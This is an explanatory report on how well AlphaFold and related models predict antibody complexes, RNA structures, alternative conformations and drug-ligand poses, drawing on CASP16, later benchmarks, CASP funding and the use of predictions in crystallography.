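The paired mutations that help AlphaFold2 find contacts within a single chain also help it find contacts between two proteins that have evolved together. An antibody and its antigen have no such shared history, because an animal produces the antibody within weeks of meeting the antigen. Related species therefore carry no record of the two surfaces adapting to each other. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two responses. One is to generate a very large number of predicted structures, and the other is to replace the part of the network that relies on this evolutionary signal, as DeepMind did in AlphaFold3.

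In 2024, one group, kozakovvajda, did much better than the rest on antibodies. It started with docking, an older technique in which a program fits two molecules together in many ways and estimates which arrangements are physically plausible. It then used several versions of AlphaFold to explore and refine the results. The group succeeded on more than 60% of the antibody targets, but there were only eight, and it scored poorly on three. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that they cannot tell how much of the success came from the docking.

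Newer programs may have narrowed the gap. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, a blog post by Tamarind Bio, a vendor of such tools, reports that three open models released in 2026 beat AlphaFold3's published results on two benchmarks, one with 172 antibody–antigen interfaces. The company says it was sceptical at first because many earlier models had done worse in independent tests than their developers reported. Its own tests supported the developers' results this time, but the tests were not blind.

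### Withholding the number of subunits

Before 2024, CASP told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained. A biologist studying a new protein may not know these numbers. In 2024 the organisers withheld them at first, then released them for a second stage.

For about 70% of the targets, many groups worked out the correct numbers, usually from related complexes with known structures. They had more trouble with large assemblies and with complexes unlike any known template. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* also found AlphaFold3 less reliable at predicting these numbers when a complex contained different kinds of chain.

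The average interface score of 0.8 comes from predictions made with the number of chains supplied. It is a fair guide for a biologist who already knows that number from other experiments, but too optimistic otherwise. As a rough estimate, if the 30% of targets with a wrong number earned no credit and the other 70% still scored 0.8, the average would fall to 0.56. The real loss is probably smaller, because a prediction with the wrong number of chains can still get some contacts right, and the complexes whose numbers are easy to guess are probably easier overall.

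The same applies to scores from earlier rounds. Entrants had the numbers in both 2020 and 2022, so the rise in scores between those years was real, but it measured progress on only part of the biologist's problem.

### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, each carrying a chemical group called a base. Bases on different parts of the chain pair up by standard rules, known as Watson–Crick pairing, and form short double helices. Less regular pairs and contacts hold these helices in place relative to each other.

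In 2024, entrants predicted the structures of 42 RNA targets. When no related structure was available as a template, almost all the predictions were poor, and neural networks did no better than older methods. The best group combined AlphaFold3, which can handle RNA as well as protein, with a traditional method and did better than AlphaFold3 alone.

Programs usually predicted the helices correctly but not the connections between them. For one target, the best prediction reproduced the Watson–Crick pairs with two discrepancies, but it missed all six irregular pairs in the measured structure and added a false one. *Hierarchical Breakdown of RNA Structure Prediction in CASP16*, a paper by one of the competing groups about its own entries, locates the main drop in accuracy at junctions where several helices meet. A program may predict the right pairs there but still arrange the helices wrongly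 in space, which shifts everything beyond the junction.

This group ranked first for complexes made of several RNA molecules, but in its paper it advises readers to treat many current models of such complexes as rough hypotheses about how the parts are organised rather than as precise structures.

A later contest on Kaggle had similar results. Lee, He and colleagues described it in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (2025), and as the title suggests, the winning approach relied on finding templates. In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP disputes claims that neural networks have solved RNA and DNA structure prediction. It says that in its own 2024 round and on Kaggle, neural networks were usually no better than classical methods, and that both kinds of method failed badly without a related structure.

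A contest that mixes RNAs with and without known relatives can therefore reward a good template search without showing whether anyone can predict a new shape. In *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides about another series of blind RNA tests, Miao (2026) proposes putting these two kinds of prediction in separate categories. Miao also warns of leaked data and writes that AlphaFold3 is "not much better" than other methods.

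### Too little data, or a harder molecule?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is probably the main reason for the poor results on RNA. The public archive released 116 structures containing only RNA in 2024, while AlphaFold2 had about 170,000 protein structures to learn from. Another explanation they consider is that RNA's shape may be inherently harder to predict, because its building blocks interact differently from those of proteins.

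Older physics-based methods also fail on new RNA shapes, even though they depend less on the number of known structures. Their failure is consistent both with RNA being harder to predict and with too few RNA structures being known, because the same methods did poorly on proteins for decades, until neural networks with enough data overtook them.

RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, is one of two models from 2026 that try to get around the shortage of data. It predicts an RNA's structure from its sequence and a list of its base pairs, without a database of related sequences. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026), it got 12 of 14 test structures right, against eight for AlphaFold3. If this advantage holds on more targets, better methods can make up for some of the missing data. However, 14 targets are few, and programs that use related sequences still had some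 advantage on larger and more complicated RNAs.

The other model, structRFM, comes from the University of Science and Technology of China. The news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that its developers trained it on about 21 million RNA sequences, each with a computed pattern of base pairs. Adding what it had learned to a program that predicts three-dimensional shapes improved the program's predictions. But computed patterns can contain errors from the program that produced them, and they mostly describe base pairing, the part of the problem that existing methods already handle best.

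A shortage of data is probably the better explanation for the RNAs that CASP has tested, since laboratories measured a definite shape for nearly all of them. But it may not explain much about RNA in general. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the vast majority of RNA molecules probably have no strongly preferred shape unless something binds to them. More measured structures alone would not help with those molecules, because they have no single shape to predict.

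### Molecules with several shapes

Many proteins also lack the single working structure that Anfinsen assumed a sequence folds into. They change shape when they bind another molecule or carry out a task. Some stretches of protein never settle into a fixed shape.

The 2024 round included ten targets for which laboratories had measured two or three distinct shapes. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that, for five of them, some groups produced reasonably accurate models of both reference shapes, meaning models with a TM-score above 0.75. The TM-score measures overall similarity on a scale up to 1. This test is lenient when two shapes are nearly identical except for one moving part, because a good model of either will score above 0.75 against both. In most cases the predictions missed the details that distinguish the shapes.

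The exception was a porin, a barrel-shaped protein that forms a channel through a membrane. When a small molecule binds to the porin, some strands of the barrel bend inwards to touch it. The best predictions of this bent shape were fairly accurate, but the protein's unbound structure was available as a template, and the archive held structures of distant relatives in the bent shape.

The porin case is relevant to a dispute over whether such programs predict alternative shapes or reproduce them from training data. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter, who study proteins that switch between folds, argue that some of AlphaFold's successes come from structures it memorised in training. Others argue that the networks have learned enough about how sequence constrains shape to find alternatives that were not in their training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the matter controversial, partly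 because the programs may succeed only where all the relevant shapes were in the training data.

CASP's evidence doesn't settle the question. A clean test needs a protein whose second shape has no relative in the archive. The 2022 round came close to this with a protein in which a single mutation caused parts to swap places in a way nobody had seen before. Several groups predicted the swap, which is evidence for prediction, but it is one case. All five partial successes in 2024 had partial templates, so they fit both views. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a shape marked as wrong may be one the protein adopts but no laboratory has observed yet.

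Flexible molecules are harder still to score. For a flexible six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein, entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes and state how common each was. The assessors compared these collections with X-ray scattering data and NMR data. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. Those that best fitted the scattering data did not rank highly on the NMR data, so the choice of laboratory data can change which method looks best for this kind of molecule.

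In another test, participants predicted the positions of water and ions around an RNA molecule. Two laboratory studies had measured these independently, so the assessors could use the agreement between the studies as the ceiling, a direct estimate that CASP lacked for single proteins in 2020. The RNA predictions fell considerably below this ceiling, though radiation damage, differences in the composition of the liquid and other factors may explain some of the gap.

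### Choosing targets that AlphaFold3 gets wrong

In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP asked laboratories for targets that AlphaFold3 could not already predict well ("If it struggles, we want it"). The organisers wanted immune complexes, RNA and DNA without known relatives, molecules with several shapes, very large assemblies, and proteins with few known relatives, such as those from viruses and parasites. They also asked for membrane proteins, although predictions for these had been as accurate as for other proteins in recent rounds, based on only 15 units.

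This sensibly directs effort towards unsolved problems, but it makes average scores hard to compare between rounds. The table shows an invented example in which the share of hard targets rises from 30% to 70%.

| Round | Share of hard targets | Score on easy targets | Score on hard targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Later, same methods | 70% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
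| Later, better methods | 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The methods in the last row are better than those in the first, but their average is lower. According to the CASP website, assessors will also apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so that readers can see the effect of any change in scoring. Applying the earlier criteria doesn't correct for a change in the targets, however.

AlphaFold3 will look worse than it is if CASP's organisers choose targets because it fails on them, even though running an old program on new targets, as CASP already does with AlphaFold3, would normally give a fair comparison. Suppose programs A and B each solve 70 of 100 candidate complexes, and 55 of these are the same. If a contest keeps only the 30 complexes that A fails on, A scores zero and B solves 15, although they are equally good overall. CASP's rule is looser than this, so the effect will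 be smaller, but a program that beats AlphaFold3 in the 2026 round has not necessarily overtaken it on proteins in general. Programs built on AlphaFold3 will probably share many of its failures and look worse than they are too.

CASP also planned a shorter prediction window because laboratories can now determine some RNA structures very quickly. In April 2026 the organisers told entrants that the first ten RNA targets were reserved for automatic servers, which would have two days for most of them. A lower RNA score in 2026 could therefore reflect harder targets, less time or the absence of human experts in that part of the round.

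Entrants, like the organisers, also turned to the new problems. A count CASP published during the round lists 269 registered groups and 35 RNA targets. By then, 103 groups had submitted predictions for RNA, slightly more than the 99 that had done so for single protein chains.

The joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which came first on single proteins, also came first on immune complexes and on complexes overall, according to Mao and Yang. It did so both in the stage where teams were not given subunit numbers and when the assessors combined the two stages. It was also the most accurate at working out those numbers, and came first among automatic servers on complexes of protein with RNA or DNA. This account comes from the supercomputing centre, one of the winners.

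The rankings suggest that combining several prediction programs, as this team did, works well on hard targets, but they do not show how many antibody complexes any team predicted correctly. The best entry can still be inaccurate. The RNA group that came first in 2024 called its own predictions rough hypotheses. Judging progress since 2024 would require the success rate on the new antibody targets and the results of the 2024 methods on the same targets.

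### Who pays for the referee

The 2026 round almost didn't happen. The grant record from CASP's main funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. The organisers had applied for a renewal the year before. In July 2025 *Science* reported, as quoted by users of the Rosetta@home message board, that the NIH had given them no assurance about the programme's future. Emergency support from the University of California, Davis, was due to run out on 8 August, and the university had told the two researchers running the programme that their jobs would end within weeks.

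Later that month Moult told the health news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to CASP. He did not disclose the amount, but said it would support CASP for about 12 months. DeepMind, the competition's best-known entrant, is also represented on CASP's scientific advisory board by John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

Several of CASP's rules make it hard for a donor to influence the scores. Laboratories outside CASP supply the answers, and assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge. A separate contest called CAPRI provides a second assessment for many complexes. A donor could more easily influence decisions made before anyone submits a prediction, such as which problems to test and which targets to accept. The 2026 choices give no sign of this, since CASP looked for AlphaFold3's failures.

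The more immediate danger is that the test stops. Claims about antibodies and RNA would then rest much more on benchmarks that developers choose and run themselves, and in Tamarind Bio's experience, many of those results fail an independent check. The gift was not a lasting replacement for a public grant, because twelve months of support from the summer of 2025 would have run out before the assessors finished their work in November 2026. DeepMind may also have less reason to give again, because it has since disbanded the group that built the program, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

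## Predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a particular protein, often an enzyme whose activity they block. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand. To improve a ligand, they want to know its pose (where it sits in the protein and what shape it takes there) and its affinity (how strongly it binds). The pose shows where the molecule has room for extra atoms, and the affinity helps chemists decide which variants to make.

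CASP first tested ligand predictions in 2022, mostly on natural molecules, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. In 2024 drug companies supplied unpublished results from their own projects. AlphaFold3 did well at predicting how the molecules sit in the proteins (their poses), but every entrant did poorly at predicting how tightly they bind (their affinities).

### Docking and co-folding

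Docking is the older way to predict a ligand's pose. A docking program needs a known or predicted structure of the protein, and the user marks a box around the pocket where the ligand probably binds. The program searches only inside that box and scores each pose with simplified rules about physical forces. AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program, normally holds the protein rigid, although real proteins often change shape when a ligand binds.

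A co-folding model takes a protein's sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and predicts the coordinates of both together. AlphaFold3, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all work this way. AlphaFold3 starts with randomly placed atoms, and a neural network trained on known structures moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. The user doesn't have to know where the pocket is, and the pocket can change shape to fit the ligand. But the network learned from examples, so its predictions aren't guaranteed to obey the physical rules that a docking program applies.

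Other methods rely on templates. They look for a known complex with a similar ligand and place the new ligand in the same way.

### The drug companies' data

Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, scored poses for 229 complexes. Of these, 189 involved the enzyme autotaxin, 20 involved Mpro (an enzyme of the Covid-19 virus), 17 involved chymase, two involved cathepsin G, and one involved WDR55 (a protein with no known binding site). *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* calls the CASP16 ligand test the most relevant to drug research in CASP's history, but notes that it covered only a handful of proteins.

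The main score measures how well the predicted distances between ligand atoms and nearby protein atoms match those in the measured structure. It runs from 0 to 1, and a missing prediction counts as 0. ClusPro, the best entrant, used templates in part of its method.

| Method | All | Chymase (17) | Cathepsin G (2) | Autotaxin (189) | Mpro (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
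| ClusPro | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Boltz-1 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| AutoDock Vina | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Only ClusPro's row comes from the blind contest. During the contest, the public version of AlphaFold3 accepted only a short list of ligands, so the assessors ran it afterwards, along with the other three programs. They checked that the neural networks had not been trained on data unavailable to entrants, and they ran all four programs automatically. These steps make the comparison reasonable, though it is weaker evidence than a blind result.

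The overall column mostly reflects performance on autotaxin. If each of the four proteins counted equally, Boltz-1 would average 0.70 and ClusPro 0.72, so the large gap between their overall scores comes from autotaxin. AlphaFold3 would stay at 0.80. Its score on Mpro is low partly because four of the 20 ligands form a chemical bond with the protein, and the assessors' runs produced no prediction for them, which counted as zeros. Without those four, AlphaFold3's average on Mpro would be about 0.79.

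After the contest, the assessors learned that some answers had leaked. Five further Mpro structures had become public well before the deadline, so the assessors excluded them. They also found 17 of the companies' affinity measurements in patents from the drug company Roche and another in a different group's publication. Removing these 18 measurements barely changed the affinity results.

### A limit of 2.5 Å or 1 Å

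Assessors also score ligand predictions by RMSD. They line up the predicted pocket with the correct one, then measure how far the ligand's atoms are from their correct places. Researchers usually count a pose as a success if this distance is at most 2.5 Å, though some use 2 Å.

AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 Å, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, so it succeeded on well over half of the complexes by the customary limit. But the CASP organisers doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept an error of 2.5 Å, and they consider 1 Å a more realistic limit. Slightly more than half of AlphaFold3's predictions fail by that standard. Many large errors also raised its average error to nearly 2 Å.

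A predicted pose can meet the customary RMSD limit even when part of the ligand is badly misplaced. Suppose a ligand has 30 atoms, and a program places 24 of them within 0.5 Å of their correct positions but puts a ring of six atoms in the wrong part of the pocket, 5 Å from where it belongs. The RMSD is √((24 × 0.5² + 6 × 5²)/30), or about 2.3 Å, which counts as a success. A chemist who wanted to attach something to that ring would be relying on the wrong position. Predictions with the same RMSD can also differ in how well they reproduce the ligand's contacts with the protein. Gilson's team shows two chymase predictions that are both 2.5 Å off, yet one scores 0.83 on these contacts and the other 0.68.

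The two CASP papers differ on the right limit. Gilson and colleagues write that drug design needs poses within 2.0 to 2.5 Å and that the field should aim for nearly 100% success by that measure. The looser limit is probably adequate for finding the pocket and the ligand's general orientation, but it is too loose for deciding whether one more carbon atom will fit, because a carbon-carbon bond is only about 1.5 Å long. Experimental error is a weak explanation for missing the stricter limit here, since most of the reference structures came from high-resolution X-ray data.

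For almost every complex, at least one group submitted an accurate pose, so users could do better by running several methods if they had a reliable way to choose among the results. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters reran another team's test with Boltz-1 and noted that the co-folding methods in that study had produced notably similar results. Running several co-folding models may therefore add less variety than their number suggests.

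### Binding strength

For affinity, CASP asked only whether a method could put the ligands of one protein in the right order. The score was Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of ligands and check whether the prediction ranks the stronger binder higher. If C pairs are in the right order and D are in the wrong order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, and random guessing averages 0. The best result in 2024 was 0.42, which means that out of every 100 pairs, about 71 were in the right order and 29 in the wrong order. Random guessing would get about 50 right.

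Even a perfect method would not match the measured order of every pair of ligands, because the laboratory measurements contain errors. Gilson's team assumed that a measured value could be off by a factor of three, added random errors of that size to the data 1,000 times, and checked how well each altered ranking matched the original. The average tau was 0.73, which means that about 87 pairs in 100 kept their order. The best entrant therefore got a little over halfway from guessing to this limit. For chymase the limit was only 0.54, because its ligands were more alike in binding strength and small errors changed their order more easily.

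The assessors did almost as well as the best entrant simply by ranking the ligands by molecular weight, on the assumption that heavier molecules bind more strongly. This rule is unreliable, since it did badly on one protein in an earlier contest. But its success here means that a tau of 0.42 is weak evidence that a method captures how a ligand and a protein interact.

In a second stage, CASP gave entrants the measured structures of the complexes and asked them to predict the affinities again. The predictions did not improve, and AutoDock Vina's ranking was worse with the measured poses than with its own. Wrong poses were therefore not the main obstacle for these methods. The assessors attributed the poor results to the formulas and networks that estimate binding strength from a structure. A program that predicted every pose correctly could still be poor at choosing the next compound for a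 drug project.

The result does not show the limit of what the field can do, because none of the entrants used free energy calculations. These slow simulations of the moving atoms did particularly well in the last round of D3R, an earlier series of blind contests held from 2016 to 2019. The best entries in the D3R contests had an average tau of 0.48, so the 2024 round shows no sign of progress, although the proteins were different.

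A modestly accurate ranking can still help someone choose a few molecules from thousands. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, predicts binding affinity as well as structure. Aspuru-Guzik's *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* documents a project that applied it to a virtual library of 10,000 molecules. The chemists made 57 compounds and found some that block the enzyme CDK2 at nanomolar concentrations, a sign of strong binding. CDK2 belongs to a thoroughly studied family of enzymes, and the project compared its compounds with 10,402 known inhibitors of such enzymes. The result is therefore weaker evidence about proteins that few chemists have studied.

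### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

All the large data sets in the 2024 test came from well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held structures of each target bound to other ligands. A method that has memorised those structures has an advantage it would not have on a new protein. *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this advantage, called Runs N' Poses, with 2,600 high-resolution complexes that became public after the models' training data ended.

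Their measure of similarity multiplies two numbers, giving a result between 0 and 1. The first is how well the new ligand overlaps with a known ligand in volume and in chemical features, such as the places where it can form hydrogen bonds. The second is the share of the new pocket's residues that also occur in the known pocket. If the ligands overlap by 0.8 but only half of the new pocket's residues occur in the known pocket, the similarity is 0.4. Each new complex's score is its highest similarity to any known complex.

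The success rate fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased. It was only about 20% for the least familiar ligand poses, according to IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, an article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine. Škrinjar's team concluded that current models largely memorise poses from their training data, which limits their use in designing new kinds of drug. In a separate benchmark, Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that co-folding models generally beat docking programs but that AlphaFold3 struggled with unfamiliar protein sequences.

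In the 2024 CASP data, by contrast, AlphaFold3's accuracy did not depend on similarity. The two findings are compatible because almost all the CASP complexes had a similarity between 0.3 and 0.9, while the worst failures in Runs N' Poses were below 0.2. Only one CASP complex, WDR55, was in that range, with a similarity of 0. AlphaFold3 found its unknown binding site and placed the ligand within 0.48 Å, a remarkable prediction that memory of a similar complex cannot explain. But one success does not show that AlphaFold3 is reliable on unfamiliar complexes, because a model that succeeds on only a fifth of them still has a one in five chance of getting any given one right.

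The decline may also show something weaker than memorisation. Any method that learns from examples tends to do worse on cases further from them, even if it has learned something general. Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder to predict, for instance because their pockets are more flexible. Better evidence comes from changing the protein and checking whether the prediction changes too.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill published such a test in 2025, using AlphaFold3 and three other co-folding models. They took the protein CDK2 bound to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced the residues that line the binding pocket. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models mostly kept ATP where it had been, sometimes with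 its atoms overlapping those of the protein. Zhang and Li's experiment with data-analysis agents used the same logic, and many of the agents' answers stayed the same after the evidence for them was removed.

This is good evidence that the models were recognising a familiar protein rather than working out whether the ligand would still bind. That matters less to someone who studies natural proteins, because evolution rarely replaces a whole pocket at once. But drug developers care about small changes to a pocket, since a single mutation can make a tumour or a virus resistant to a drug.

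### Impossible poses and the developers' response

A pose can also be close to the right place and still be physically impossible. Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane built PoseBusters, a set of automatic checks for bonds of the wrong length, flat rings that have buckled, atoms that overlap and molecules with the wrong handedness (a mirror image of the real one). They tested five neural-network docking programs from before AlphaFold3 against two conventional ones. The neural networks scored better when judged by a distance limit alone, but once impossible poses counted as failures, none of the five beat the conventional programs.

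The 2024 AlphaFold3 paper reported that the model beat conventional docking on the PoseBusters complexes without being given the protein's structure, but that it got the molecule's handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases. Boltz and Protenix, another open model, use a correction called steering, which pushes the atoms towards chemically possible arrangements while the model is placing them. This corrects impossible shapes but does not help the model choose the right pocket.

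Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that built AlphaFold3 with DeepMind, acknowledged in February 2026 that benchmarks had revealed a gap in accuracy for structures unlike the training examples.

### IsoDDE

The company made that admission when announcing its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, those with a similarity of at most 0.2. If AlphaFold3 succeeds on about 20% of them, IsoDDE would succeed on more than 40% and might still fail on about half. That would be a large advance on the complexes where earlier models were weakest, but it would not justify saying that the problem is solved for these complexes.

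Isomorphic also reports that IsoDDE predicts affinities more accurately than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost. If independent tests confirm this, it will matter more to chemists than the improvement in poses, because the 2024 results were weaker on affinity than on poses.

Outsiders can check only part of this comparison. The Runs N' Poses complexes are public, so anyone can repeat AlphaFold3's side. The company behind IsoDDE published a technical report but not the program. The measured structures were public long before the announcement, so the result also depends on the company having kept them and close relatives of them out of its training data. Other companies also announce proprietary models with benchmarks from their own technical reports. Walters describes one such model, Genesis Molecular AI's PEARL, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking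 For*.

A blind contest would remove the doubt about training data. For its 2026 round, CASP again asked for sets of complexes from drug design, this time covering "a wide range of realistic conditions". It appointed Janani Durairaj, one of the creators of Runs N' Poses, to assess the ligand predictions, so the assessment will probably separate familiar complexes from unfamiliar ones. Mao and Yang reported results from the closing conference in Rome, but these include no ranking for ligands, so they don't show whether anyone has improved on AlphaFold3's 2024 poses.

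### OpenBind's new structures

OpenBind, a British project, is measuring new complexes and publishing them. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes the project's release of 717 structures and an open co-folding model, OpenBind-0. The structures come from FatA, an enzyme involved in making fatty acids, and from the enzymes that copy the genetic material of the dengue and Zika viruses. Most of the ligands are fragments, very small molecules that chemists use as starting points for drugs.

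On complexes newer than its training data, OpenBind-0 performs about as well as AlphaFold3. Steering raised the share of its poses that were both accurate and physically possible from 48% to 61%, but its results varied far more from protein to protein. At least one of its 25 attempts was right for 92.2% of ligands for an enterovirus protease, compared with 28.2% for FatA, where Protenix did better with 39.4%. The co-folding models succeeded on only 7.7% of ligands for the dengue enzyme and 6.7% for the Zika enzyme.

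These figures overstate the models' practical accuracy, because they count the best of 25 attempts, and a chemist with no measured structure cannot tell which attempt that is. When only the model's first choice counted, success on the protease fell from 92.2% to 73.8%. In 2024, AlphaFold3's confidence estimates had a Kendall's tau of 0.53 with the actual accuracy of its poses, so they ranked about three in four pairs of predictions correctly. The estimates help a chemist choose a pose, but many wrong poses still look trustworthy. A ligand's size and flexibility are little help in spotting wrong poses, since Gilson's team found almost no relation between either property and the accuracy of the predicted pose.

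On the viral enzymes, the models often chose the wrong pocket or gave the right one the wrong shape. Colbert attributes this to the enzymes' flexibility and the lack of similar structures in the training data. More data would probably help with the second cause, and OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes in five years. The 717 structures are about 0.14% of that. In OpenBind's first experiments, extra training on fragments bound to the same protein improved predictions much more for some targets than for others. The flexible proteins may therefore need better methods as well as more examples.

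## What laboratories did with predicted structures

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and put about 365,000 predicted structures online for anyone to use. Measuring one structure can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a study by two economists of what followed the release. In 2025 laboratories sent a record number of new structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, although they had good reason to stop measuring if predictions could replace measurements. Many crystallographers now start from a prediction to get their measured structure faster.

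### Predictions against crystal data

After the 2020 CASP round, the organisers argued that some disagreements between prediction and measurement might be due to laboratory error. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this idea by going back to the X-ray data.

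X-ray crystallography produces an electron density map, which shows where the electrons in a crystal are concentrated. A crystallographer then builds a model of the protein to fit the map. Terwilliger's team took structures that laboratories had deposited between December 2021 and May 2022. They recalculated the maps without using the laboratories' models, kept the 102 maps that passed a quality check, and measured how well AlphaFold2's predictions fitted them.

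Some predictions fitted the maps remarkably well, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the laboratories' models. Part of the misfit came from a slight bend across the whole molecule or from domains at the wrong angle. Correcting for both raised the average only to 0.67, so many local errors remained. The team had used AlphaFold predictions as starting points for calculating the maps, so any leftover bias would have favoured AlphaFold, but the laboratories' models still fitted much better wherever they disagreed with the predictions.

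AlphaFold2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a score above 90 counts as very high. The table compares these scores with the distance between the predicted and measured positions. Its last row gives the same figures for pairs of crystal structures of one protein, which differ slightly because proteins are flexible and contacts vary between crystals.

| | Median difference | Share of residues more than 2 Å apart |
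|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But even a very confident prediction differs from a crystal structure about twice as much as a second crystal structure of the same protein would. Most residues predicted with high confidence are close to the right place, but a minority are badly wrong, so a biologist who knows only the typical error will underestimate the risk of a large one.

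AlphaFold2 was less accurate on the side groups that stick out from the backbone, which CASP's main score ignores. About 20% of those it predicted with at least moderate confidence pointed in a clearly different direction from the laboratory's model, and 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. The team also listed 733 residues that the laboratories had specifically mentioned in their papers, usually because they matter to the protein's function. Of these, 7% were also incompatible with the data, so the predictions were no more reliable for the residues biologists cared about most.

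The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaFold2 because both crystals in a pair contained the same ligands and other molecules, while AlphaFold2 doesn't account for ligands. Some of its errors may therefore be correct descriptions of the protein on its own, but these are of little help to someone who needs the shape with the ligand in place.

In other respects, the sample favored AlphaFold. Its predictions had very high confidence for 86% of residues in these proteins, compared with only 36% across all human proteins. Many of the remaining human residues belong to stretches with no fixed shape, which experiments often can't show either. The team also dropped more than half of its initial 215 structures because the maps were not good enough. Since the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, this step probably removed some of the worst predictions.

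An error of about 1 Å can spoil a predicted ligand pose, but Terwilliger and colleagues note that it hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. They recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and measuring any detail that a conclusion depends on.

### Solving crystals with a prediction

Crystallographers found a use for the predictions that doesn't require them to be right in every detail. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into thousands of separate waves, each of which makes a spot on a detector. The electron density ρ at a point x is a sum over these waves:

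ρ(x) = (1/V) Σₕ |Fₕ| cos(2π h·x − φₕ)

Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, h labels a spot, |Fₕ| is the strength of its wave and φₕ is the wave's phase, meaning how far its peaks are shifted. The brightness of a spot gives the strength, but the detector does not record the phase, which is also needed to calculate the map.

Crystallographers usually recover the missing phases by molecular replacement. They take the known structure of a similar protein, work out how it would sit in the crystal, and calculate the phases it would produce. Combining these phases with the measured strengths gives a rough map. They correct the model to fit the map, calculate better phases from the corrected model, and repeat the process. The method needs no extra experiment, but before 2021 it needed a similar protein whose structure someone had already measured. As a rule of thumb, the two sequences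 had to match at 30% or more of their positions.

A predicted structure can replace the known structure of a similar protein as the starting model for interpreting X-ray data. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of the program's early use, reports that this has worked in cases where every starting model from the archive of known structures had failed, including a protein with a fold nobody had seen before. A tool described in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* automatically alternates between predicting the structure and rebuilding it against the X-ray data.

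Hill and Stein measured how quickly crystallographers adopted predicted structures. Before July 2021, crystallographers used molecular replacement for just under half of the structures whose sequences matched nothing in the archive. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points. The increase was only five to seven points for structures with close relatives in the archive, where the method was already standard. By early 2024, among structures with a reported starting model, more than half of those for proteins without a measured relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for proteins with one.

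Laboratory work changed right after AlphaFold's release, and it changed most where crystallographers had lacked a starting model, which is strong evidence that AlphaFold caused the change. A prediction only has to be close enough to give usable phases, because the crystallographer can then use the X-ray data to find its errors.

### The number of new structures

*PDB Statistics*, from RCSB PDB, the American partner that helps run the archive, lists the number of structures released each year. The table also includes the final 2025 total from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

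| Year | All methods | X-ray crystallography | Cryo-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,169 | 9,853 | 882 |
| 2021 | 12,586 | 9,237 | 2,951 |
| 2025 | 17,589 | 10,084 | 7,240 |

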